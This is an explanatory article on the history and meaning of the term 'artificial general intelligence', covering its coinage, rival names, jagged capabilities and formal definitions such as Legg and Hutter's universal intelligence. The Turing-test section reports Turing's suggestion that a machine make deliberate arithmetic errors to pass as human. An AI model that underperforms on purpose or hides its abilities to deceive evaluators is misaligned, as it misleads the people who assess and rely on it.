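# The term "artificial general intelligence" and whether human-level AI needs a new name

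## What the name AGI is for, and three reasons to want another

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for machine intelligence with roughly the breadth and competence of a human's, though nobody has settled exactly where the threshold lies. Researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s to distinguish such intelligence from the AI that already existed, which they called narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task or a few related ones, such as reading zip codes or detecting credit card fraud.

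The standard example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such programs with animals in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a beaver can't learn to build a hive. A human can learn to do both by watching them.

Unlike Deep Blue, a system that can take up any office task is what people mean by "general". It might be asked to reconcile a pile of receipts on Monday, compare a supplier's new contract with last year's on Tuesday, and find out on Wednesday why customers in one region have stopped reordering. Its makers had none of these jobs particularly in mind. It may do some of them only tolerably, and it need not be as good at anything as Deep Blue is at chess.

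Breadth and skill are separate qualities. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them for almost anything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, takes both examples from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who concludes that AGI arrived when machines gained language. But most people who use the term mean breadth plus skill somewhere near a person's, and much of the argument is about how near.

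Two related terms avoid some of this. "General-purpose AI" covers any model that people can use for many different tasks, and doesn't imply that the model reaches human level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt it to a variety of jobs. "Human-level AI" matches people in what it can do, whether or not it behaves like them.

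### A name, a definition and a test

Arguments about AGI tend to mix up the name, the definition and the test. A name is only a label, a definition is the condition that something must meet to deserve the label, and a test is a procedure for checking whether it does. Since nobody can check everything, a test covers only a sample of cases.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it supplies a name, a definition and a test. It keeps the name AGI and defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. The test covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025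 successor GPT-5 scored 57%.

Any one of these could change without the others changing. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices, and different weights would give GPT-5 a different score under the same definition. They also say their definition is about human-level AI, not AI that could take over the economy, so they could have used the name "human-level AI" without changing any test items.

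Many people offer only one or two of the set. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, offered a test and declined to give a definition. He thought that asking what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think" would end in something like a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and must say which is which. He did not claim that passing the test logically guarantees thought, a point that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes and popular accounts often leave out.

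In its charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and others who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagreed. The dispute could continue indefinitely, because the charter includes no test for AGI and no procedure for counting economically valuable work. In September 2026, the heads of two large companies declared that AGI had arrived, or as good as arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

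Anyone who turns a definition of AGI into a test has to make choices that the definition leaves open, and those choices can decide the verdict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. Even a good score may not show that a machine meets the definition. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the same inference may fail for a machine with the same mark.

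If the problem is that nobody agrees on a test for AGI, a new name will not solve it.

### Three separate complaints

People who want to replace "AGI" usually have one of three complaints, though they don't always notice which. Some think the term has become too vague. Others object that "general" doesn't cover the possibility that a machine behaves exactly like a person, and a third group objects that it doesn't cover the possibility of a machine with a mind.

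The most common reason to want another name is that "AGI" is vague. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, with no single meaning that everyone shares. This did little harm for a long time, when each AI system could do only one thing. All the definitions were far off in the same direction, so people understood roughly what a speaker meant. Toner adds that if machines had then improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to a high schooler to a PhD, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

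AI capabilities did not improve evenly. They are jagged, meaning that a system exceeds people at some tasks and falls well short of them at others, often when people would expect one ability to come with the other. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 consultants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that consultants with a language model far outperformed those without one when the work was within its abilities, but fell behind them on an equally hard task that wasn't. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 are also uneven. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories, which adults do throughout the day.

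Sometimes AI systems do better or worse than humans at the same kind of work depending on how much time both are given. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best systems scored about four times as high as human experts when everyone had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the systems when everyone had 32 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) takes this comparison from a 2025 survey. It is old for this field, and developers have since replaced the models tested. One model's weaknesses are a poor guide to the next model's. A more recent figure in the same paper is that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

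Jaggedness made the vagueness of "AGI" a problem, because it lets a system meet one definition years before another. The leading systems of 2026 meet some definitions and miss others. Musser reports that by some older definitions AI reached AGI several years ago, while other researchers still find essential abilities missing. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Earlier that year he had listed continual learning, memory and consistency among the things still to fix.

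So the choice of words has become a practical matter. Different definitions imply different dates and different triggers for action, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. A system might meet an economic definition of AGI but lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. A planner who hears "AGI is here" needs to know which kind of system to plan for.

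A new name would help only if it came with a narrower definition that people stuck to. Aguilera Briones argues that the leading attempts to define AGI measure different things: performance on tasks, mental abilities, and how efficiently a system learns new skills. If all three camps adopted a new word, they would still disagree about what it meant.

The complaint about behaviour is different in kind. It concerns behavioural indistinguishability, the condition of a machine that judges cannot tell from a person by anything it does or says. "AGI" would describe such a machine poorly even if everybody agreed on a definition, because "general" refers to the range of things a machine can do and leaves out how it does them. "Human-level AI" has the same gap. The vocabulary does lack something here, though people may seldom need to talk about it.

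The complaint about minds is older than the term AGI. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest reading of this demand, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, and that people usually rely on a "polite convention" that everyone does. He accepted that there is some mystery about consciousness, but thought his question about machines could be answered without solving it. In *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treats this as a concession that a complete account of what a thinker can do would still leave open why any of it feels like something.

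A mind without general intelligence is also at least conceivable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky separate sentience, the capacity to feel, from the abilities that go with higher intelligence. On their view, a sentient AI with no language or grasp of office work would be more like a living animal than a wind-up toy, and it would be wrong to hurt it without a strong reason.

The claim about minds already has a name, "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle used for the thesis that a suitable computer program has a mind in the same sense that people do. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, notes that others now use the term more or less interchangeably with "AGI" or "human-level AI". A new name could lose its intended meaning in the same way. The drift also goes the opposite way. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence (AI far more capable than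 humans in most or all respects), or use it when they are wondering whether the machine is conscious.

### As capable as a person, or mistakable for one

The complaint about behaviour depends on separating two properties that are easy to confuse. A system is as capable as a human if it can do what humans do, and indistinguishable from a human if a judge can't tell the two apart. A system can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

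| | Judges can tell it from a person | Judges cannot tell it from a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Can do the range of work a person can** | A system with superhuman knowledge and speed, which answers a tax question, a chemistry question and a question in Finnish within the same two seconds | A remote colleague who does the job for years, slips up about as often as everyone else, and turns out to be a program (hypothetical) |
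| **Cannot** | A chess program | A chatbot that passes for a person in a short chat and could not do the job it claims to have |

The chess program and the imaginary colleague cause no confusion, but the other two cases do. They exist because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it, "some human behavior is unintelligent" and some intelligent behaviour is inhuman.

A capable system can be recognized as a machine because it performs too well. Turing wrote in 1950 that a judge could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic, because of its "deadly accuracy", and he proposed that the machine make mistakes on purpose. One of his own sample exchanges may demonstrate this. Someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621. The right answer is 105721. To pass Turing's test, a machine has to be slower and worse than it could be, which is an odd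 thing to demand of an intelligent system. AISafety.info makes a similar point by noting that it is harder to walk exactly like a turtle than to walk faster than one.

Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that the test is one of normal human behaviour, errors included, whereas companies build chatbots to be correct because hardly anyone will pay for one that misspells words as often as the average person. As the models improve, they should therefore go from too bad to seem human, to about right, to too good. This may well describe the products companies release, but it does less to show what is possible, and Kabbach doesn't claim otherwise. A developer could train a model on ordinary people's mistakes, though it would be hard to work out which mistakes are ordinary.

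Chatbots that can pass as human in a short conversation already exist. In one experiment, nearly three in four judges choosing between a chatbot and a real human picked the chatbot as the person, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* A language model learns from human writing, so sounding like a human writer for a few minutes is close to what its developers trained it to do. A short chat gives a judge almost no evidence of whether the model could keep a company's accounts for a year.

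How much the judges get to see also matters. Turing had the players type so that their voices would not give them away. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested speech instead. They collected 2,968 human judgements on spoken dialogues between 28 people and nine leading speech systems, and none of the nine passed. The same model could in principle sit in the right-hand column when it types and in the left-hand one when it talks, with no change in what it knows or can do. "Indistinguishable from a human" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the channel, the length of the conversation and the kind of judge.

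Engineers have begun to treat human-likeness as a goal in itself. *HAL* (2026) used 557 Turing-test games, each with one conversation between two humans and one between a human and a machine. A language model guessed which witness was human and gave its reasons. From those reasons, *HAL* extracted 32 traits that repeatedly separate the human conversations from the machine ones.

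## How the term was coined and adopted

### The names before AGI

"Artificial intelligence" once meant roughly what "artificial general intelligence" means now. In the summer of 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for $13,500 for ten men to study artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College for two months. They conjectured that scientists could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to learn how to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves, and solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve.

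Their application survives, so its date and wording are known, but it doesn't prove that they invented the phrase. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* notes that they used it without quotation marks or any other sign that it was new, so either people were already saying it or its meaning seemed obvious. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, other researchers quickly adopted it without a formal definition.

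*Artificial General Intelligence: A Gentle Introduction* (Wang, 2007) recounts that mainstream AI turned to specialized problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original goal of building a machine with the full range of human abilities had proved so hard. The term "AI" also acquired a bad reputation. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes how research during the "AI winter" of about 1975 to 1995 split into fields with their own names, such as pattern recognition and data mining. Because "AI" no longer implied the original goal, researchers who still pursued it needed another name for it.

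Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came closest to the modern term. In a speech they published in 1958, Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they could handle would soon be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This was a very optimistic forecast, though *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) presents it as a definition of general intelligence. In 1976 he and Newell called the target "general intelligent action", meaning action with the same scope as human intelligence. Wiktionary's *artificial general intelligence* still lists the phrase as a synonym, but hardly anyone uses it. It is an awkward name for something people want to build, because it describes what a system does rather than the system itself.

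"Strong AI" lasted longer but acquired two meanings. Searle used it for a thesis about minds that he stated in order to refute, dated to 1980 by *ai agi definitions timeline*, an unsigned list of historical definitions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later used it for machines as broadly capable as people, in contrast to "narrow AI". After that, a forecast of strong AI could be about either minds or broad capability.

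"Human-level AI" had no such double meaning. McCarthy, one of the people behind the Dartmouth application, had once called the goal simply AI, but he used the longer term in the title of a 1996 paper, *From Here to Human-Level AI*. Nils Nilsson, a veteran researcher at Stanford, called a 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, which suggests he expected skepticism. He argued that achieving human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the jobs people are paid for.

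Researchers avoided the phrase "human-level AI" mainly because, after decades of failed predictions, they feared sounding like dreamers. It became "less taboo" in the mid-2000s, though still far from popular, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field by the computer scientist Pei Wang. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, objects to the phrase for a different reason. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he argues that a machine able to match people at everything would be far better than them at many things, as computers already are at multiplying large numbers, so "human-level" would describe it badly. He made that argument in hindsight, and it didn't influence the choice of term in 2002. Plenty of people still use "human-level AI" as a plain description.

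### Gubrud's paper on war

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war. Mark Gubrud, who worked in the physics department of the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. His abstract describes a poster, but the header of the full paper calls it a draft for a talk, so it isn't clear whether he ever read the phrase aloud to an audience.

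Most of the paper concerns assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could copy themselves and then manufacture weapons. Gubrud thought one generation of copying might take as little as fifteen minutes. A country that started one generation late would have about half its rival's forces, so each side would feel pressure to build early and perhaps strike first.

Gubrud brought AI into the argument because it would take people out of this process. People limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, he wrote, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". If machines replaced them, a government could order the whole apparatus into action without delay or resistance. He therefore needed a name for AI that could do any job, from running a mine to planning a battle.

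He defined advanced AGI as AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. He thought it might arrive within the first few decades of the 21st century.

Gubrud added that such systems could be modelled on the human brain but didn't have to be, and that they need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that their job didn't require. He expected them to be only roughly human in form. They would probably exceed human ability as soon as they matched it, since a machine doesn't tire and can be copied without twenty years of schooling. People today complain that "AGI" does not cover minds or human-like behaviour, but the term's earliest known user left these out on purpose.

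The paper is strong evidence because Gubrud put the phrase and its meaning in writing at the time. But he doesn't seem to have thought of it as a fixed term. He also wrote "advanced artificial intelligence", "humanoid artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI", and he defined "advanced artificial general intelligence", which allows for a less advanced kind. There is no sign that AI researchers took the term from him.

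### A title for a book

The name that caught on, "artificial general intelligence", came out of an email discussion around 2002 that is known only from recollections. Goertzel has told the story at least three times, in a 2011 blog post, a 2020 podcast interview and his 2023 paper. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who took part, has told it at least twice. The oldest account dates from about nine years after the event, and none reproduces the emails. The accounts agree on what happened but differ on who deserves the credit.

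Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines that could think as broadly as people, or more broadly. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, says he knew this was too controversial. The title implied that other AI was not real. In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he gives another reason for not using it, which is that he was doing narrow AI himself, for instance on genomics data, and thought that was real AI too.

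Goertzel asked his friends for a better title. They considered "broad AI" and "wide AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind in the late 1990s, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Pei Wang, another former employee, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others thought Americans would read "GAI" as "gay". Goertzel chose AGI without much enthusiasm, as the best title available.

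IBM, in a widely read explainer, and Press (2024), in *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI: A Very Short History*, both repeat the account that Legg coined the term. By 2020 Goertzel was less sure, saying that either Legg or Voss had suggested it and that perhaps each believed he had invented it. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which Voss co-wrote, credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly, and Voss told an interviewer from Intel that "three of us decided on the book title".

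The 2011 account probably deserves the most weight because it is the earliest and because Goertzel uses it to disclaim credit that other people were giving him. The accounts are also compatible if Legg wrote the term and the others persuaded the group to adopt it.

The term appealed partly because it echoed one from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g, or general intelligence, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. As Goertzel remembers it, Legg and Voss reasoned that psychology already had "general intelligence", so the machine version would be "artificial general intelligence".

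The analogy with the g factor is loose. The g factor is a pattern in how people differ, and it exists because people's abilities are correlated. In his 2023 paper, Goertzel notes that psychologists still argue about what IQ tests measure, and that the g factor offers no clear way to decide whether cats are smarter than dogs. It fits jagged AI systems even less well, because their abilities aren't correlated.

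### Which dates are right

Springer's record for Goertzel and Pennachin (2006), *Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a hardcover publication date of 30 November 2006 and a copyright date of 2007. The record is better evidence than Goertzel's three accounts, which all say the book was published in 2005, because he was working from memory and Wang also gives 2006. The copyright date may explain why IBM dates the book to 2007 and why Press dates even the coinage to that year.

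*Introduction: Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang and Goertzel, 2006) opens the proceedings of a workshop held in the Washington area on 20 and 21 May 2006. The workshop already had AGI in its name, so the term was in public use at least six months before the book that people usually credit with launching it.

Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years after the naming. In 2011 he wrote that "someone" had brought it to his attention, and that he and Gubrud, who lived fairly near each other in Maryland, first met when Gubrud came to the "Second AGI Conference in 2010". In the 2020 interview, Gubrud himself comes up to him and mentions the paper. The conference date in the 2011 account can't be right, because the conferences have taken place every year since 2008, so the second was in 2009. That one met in Arlington, Virginia, a short drive from both men, while the 2010 conference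 was in Lugano, Switzerland. Goertzel more likely misremembered the year than the number.

Gubrud may not have been the first to use the term. Dictionary.com's entry still lists it as "first recorded in 2005–10", which Gubrud's 1997 paper disproves, and an older document could likewise show that the term predates 1997.

An earlier use of "artificial intelligence" than the one credited in the Oxford English Dictionary has already turned up. The dictionary dates the term to the Dartmouth application, based on a citation that Fred Shapiro, a Yale researcher who looks for early uses of words, sent in many years ago. He then tried hard to find an older use, and by 2022 he felt that searching before 1955 was probably hopeless. A robot in a 1951 science fiction story, quoted in *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025), has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human", but there the phrase means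 the robot's own mind, not a field of research. Then *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Shapiro, 2026) reported a January 1947 issue of a trade magazine for the paper industry. The magazine credits "research into artificial intelligence" with a machine called Ace that had memory, judgement and choice. This was presumably the Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing had designed but nobody had yet built.

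The term "artificial general intelligence" is easy to invent independently. Goertzel calls it obvious in hindsight, and has joked that he is waiting for some Russian to turn up with a paper from 1953 that uses it. But no one can rule out that a member of the 2002 group had seen Gubrud's phrase and forgotten it. Goertzel knew some of the group through futurist circles, where people also read about nanotechnology, the subject of Gubrud's paper. Independent invention is the simpler explanation, though the surviving accounts are not enough to confirm it.

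### What Goertzel thinks of the name

In 2002, the obvious alternative to "artificial general intelligence" was Kurzweil's "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin objected that the opposite of strong is weak, and calling existing systems weak seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had made them. Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. They also objected that Kurzweil contrasted "strong" with "narrow", which aren't opposites.

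They also objected that Searle's meaning was already established in philosophy. Goertzel's summaries of Searle suggest how unclear the phrase had become. In 2011 he described the thesis as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. In 2020 he called it the hypothesis that digital computers could be truly conscious. Searle was writing about whether running the right program is enough to make a mind. The 2011 summary is instead about what observers should assume, which is closer to Turing's "polite convention" about other people.

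Goertzel doesn't much like the term "AGI" either. To him, "artificial" suggests a tool made for a purpose, whereas he hopes that such systems will become agents in their own right. He also doubts the contrast with "natural", since people and machines are both part of nature. He says "engineered", as opposed to "evolved", would be more accurate, and he prefers "synthetic intelligence", a term his friend Joscha Bach uses.

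The word "general" overstates what real systems can do, because every real system is better at some problems than at others. Goertzel's example of true generality is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. It could cope with any environment that a computer can simulate, but it would need infinite computing power. Real systems can only be general to a degree. At the 2010 conference, Goertzel presented a formal definition meant to separate how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has.

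Nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of it. Researchers now tend to treat it as maximizing expected future reward, which Goertzel considers "pathological in various ways". He is more sympathetic to a friend's idea of a system that keeps revising itself along with its environment, with no fixed goal to maximize.

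"They're all bad," he concluded in 2020. He values the name for practical reasons. Everyone knows what AI is, so technical people understand "AGI" at once, and the term gave a scattered group of researchers a shared name. His criticisms would also apply to most replacements. "Synthetic general intelligence" would fix only one of the three words, and any name that keeps "intelligence" would keep the most serious problem.

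### From forty researchers to company missions

About 40 researchers attended the 2006 workshop, and they didn't agree on how to build AGI or exactly what it was. This mattered less than it might seem because the name mainly described the kind of work they were doing. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2006 book, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast the book's projects with "the vast bulk of the AI field", which they call narrow. In *Introduction: What Is the Matter Here?*, Wang and Goertzel later defined AGI as research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, so people could work in AGI even if no one had built a generally intelligent system.

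Press quotes Legg telling the journalist Cade Metz that around 2007, anyone who talked about general AI risked being taken for an eccentric or a crank. Legg kept the term "AGI" out of his doctoral thesis because it was too controversial. The thesis, which he finished in 2008, is called *Machine Super Intelligence*, so he can't have been hiding his ambition. By then "AGI" had become associated with a small group, and a young researcher might reasonably prefer not to be identified with it.

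Legg took the idea into industry when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. He is now its chief AGI scientist. Press considers him the key person in bringing the old talk of human-like machines into deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that came to dominate the field from about 2012. Goertzel's circle had mostly favoured other methods, so the term passed to people with a different technique, far more money and, before long, much better results.

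OpenAI adopted the term more gradually. Its launch announcement in December 2015 referred to "digital intelligence" and "human-level AI". By 2018, when it published the charter whose definition of AGI has caused so much argument, it was calling its goal AGI. Its mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. Many groups besides the two companies were also pursuing AGI by the end of the decade. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, according to a 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*.

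Researchers chose the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book of academic papers and used it for years when it was more likely to lose them a job than to sell anything. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a partnership with OpenAI whose aims included achieving AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) puts the partnership at $10 billion. The same paper quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which calls AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". That description is wrong about the term's history.

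Erler and Müller observe that from about 2010 "AI" became a buzzword that everyone wanted to be associated with. A company with larger ambitions therefore had the same reason as Goertzel to want a word that set it apart. By 2025 AGI had become so central that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, urged researchers to give it up as a goal. Goertzel's authors could share the term while disagreeing about what it meant, because little depended on the answer. The meaning mattered more to OpenAI and Microsoft, because OpenAI expected to build such a machine and Microsoft was paying for it.

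## What researchers mean by AGI

Shane Legg thinks he may have made a mistake in 2002 by proposing the name "AGI" without a definition. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, he says he meant it as a label for a field of study. But people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. Answering that question requires an exact definition, which a field of study can do without.

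Legg has since helped write three definitions that set quite different standards. Anyone who defines AGI has to decide whom to compare the machine with, which tasks count, how well the machine must do them, and whether to measure what it can do or how efficiently it learns.

### A formula without people

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) sought a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. Nearly all describe an individual who deals with the outside world, tries to succeed at something, and adapts to situations that nobody could have listed in advance. They summarized this as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

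To turn the sentence into mathematics, they needed a way to describe any task. In their scheme, an agent takes actions, and an environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. One of their examples is a game in which somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will come up heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best plan is always to guess "one", which wins half the time, while "none" and "two" each win a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and switch. The agent can learn the goal from the rewards, as a dog does from treats, so it doesn't need to understand language.

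An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent, μ for an environment, and Υ (upsilon) for the agent's overall score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent would get, on average, in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so that none counts for more just because its rewards are larger. The Σ means adding up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.

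K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost always have high complexity because no description of them is much shorter than the digits themselves. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves the environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

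The weights have to be unequal, since infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next. A more complicated formula with fourth powers fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for reasoning in the simpler way.

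Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 bits and 10 bits. Agent A does well in the simple one and very badly in the complex one. Agent B is mediocre in the simple one and perfect in the complex one.

| | Simple environment (weight 1/8) | Complex environment (weight 1/1,024) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 | 0 | about 0.113 |
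| **Agent B** | 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 | 1 × 0.00098 = 0.00098 | about 0.063 |

B would score higher than A on a plain average, 0.75 to 0.45. Under the formula, A scores higher because the simple environment has 128 times the weight of the complex one. B's perfect performance in the complex environment adds less than 0.001 to its score. To overtake A, B would have to master 51 more environments of 10 bits each while A scored nothing in them.

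Deep Blue gets a very low score for much the same reason, since chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rate it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it has tried, usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward, and acts at random a tenth of the time.

They don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain processes information from the senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. Without knowing where humans fall on the scale, nobody can use it to tell whether a machine has reached human level, so the formula is a poor definition of AGI, whatever its merits as a definition of intelligence. The scale also has no threshold, only a maximum, the score of Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI.

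Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no procedure can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer a good defence, based on a comparison with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

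The weights are a more serious problem because an environment's complexity depends on the programming language used to write its program. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. But a few bits matter a great deal when simple environments carry so much of the weight. The two environments in the example above differ in complexity by only 7 bits, and in a language that reversed their complexities, B would win by about 0.125 to 0.001.

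*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for Legg and Hutter's definition. The principle does seem insufficient to justify it. Occam's razor is advice for an agent that doesn't know what kind of environment it is in. It doesn't follow that anyone should care more about success in simple environments, and most of what people might want from AGI, such as running a hospital, is not simple.

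### Knowing or learning

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can't yet do much, is as intelligent as an adult. Researchers still disagree about this. Legg and Hutter note that most standard intelligence tests consist of one-off problems, so the tests measure the ability to learn only indirectly, through what a person already knows. Someone who learns fast but had little schooling may do badly.

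In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, treats intelligence as the ability to learn. He defines it as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, and calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He argues that a fair comparison between systems has to account for what each one knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and generalization difficulty, which is roughly how far the new tasks differ from anything in that practice.

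Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but one needed ten million practice hands and the other needed twenty. Chollet would call the quick learner far more intelligent, unless its makers had built card strategy into it. He argues that with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce almost any level of skill in a system that can't cope with anything new.

This definition captures something the others tend to miss, but it is hard to apply. A language model has read far more than any person could, and it isn't obvious how much of that reading should count as practice for a particular card game. People are born with whatever evolution supplied, and nobody can quantify that either. Chollet proposes comparing general AI with people and basing it on similar starting knowledge.

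*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. An engineer who took thirty years to become brilliant at designing bridges is surely intelligent in some sense, even if a colleague could have become as good in ten.

People sometimes confuse Chollet's definition with his test, ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the test shows a few examples of coloured grids that follow a pattern, and the machine has to work out the pattern and complete a new grid. "There's nothing about ARC that's general," the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht complains in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Recht may be right about the puzzles, but one could accept his complaint and still define intelligence as Chollet does.

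### Which people

Most researchers define AGI by comparing a machine with people, so they have to choose which people. Legg now uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He defined AGI in nearly the same words on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He reasons that with a lower bar, the machine would fail at things we expect people to manage, and with a much higher one, many people would fail even though we think of people as having general intelligence.

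Legg places "full AGI" above minimal AGI, and superintelligence above that. Full AGI covers everything that human minds can do, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg has tried several definitions of superintelligence and says each had a significant problem.

Legg has also described a test for minimal AGI. Testers would first give the machine a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know typical human performance. If it fails any of them, it isn't AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to look for any other mental task that people can typically do and the machine can't. The team may use any method, including looking inside the machine. If the team finds nothing, Legg would say that for most practical purposes AGI is here.

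The word "minimal" is a little misleading, because Legg's standard describes a kind of composite human with no weak spots, and a typical person probably wouldn't meet it. People can typically do each task, but one failure is enough to fail the test. A person who could do 99% of 1,000 such tasks would still fail ten.

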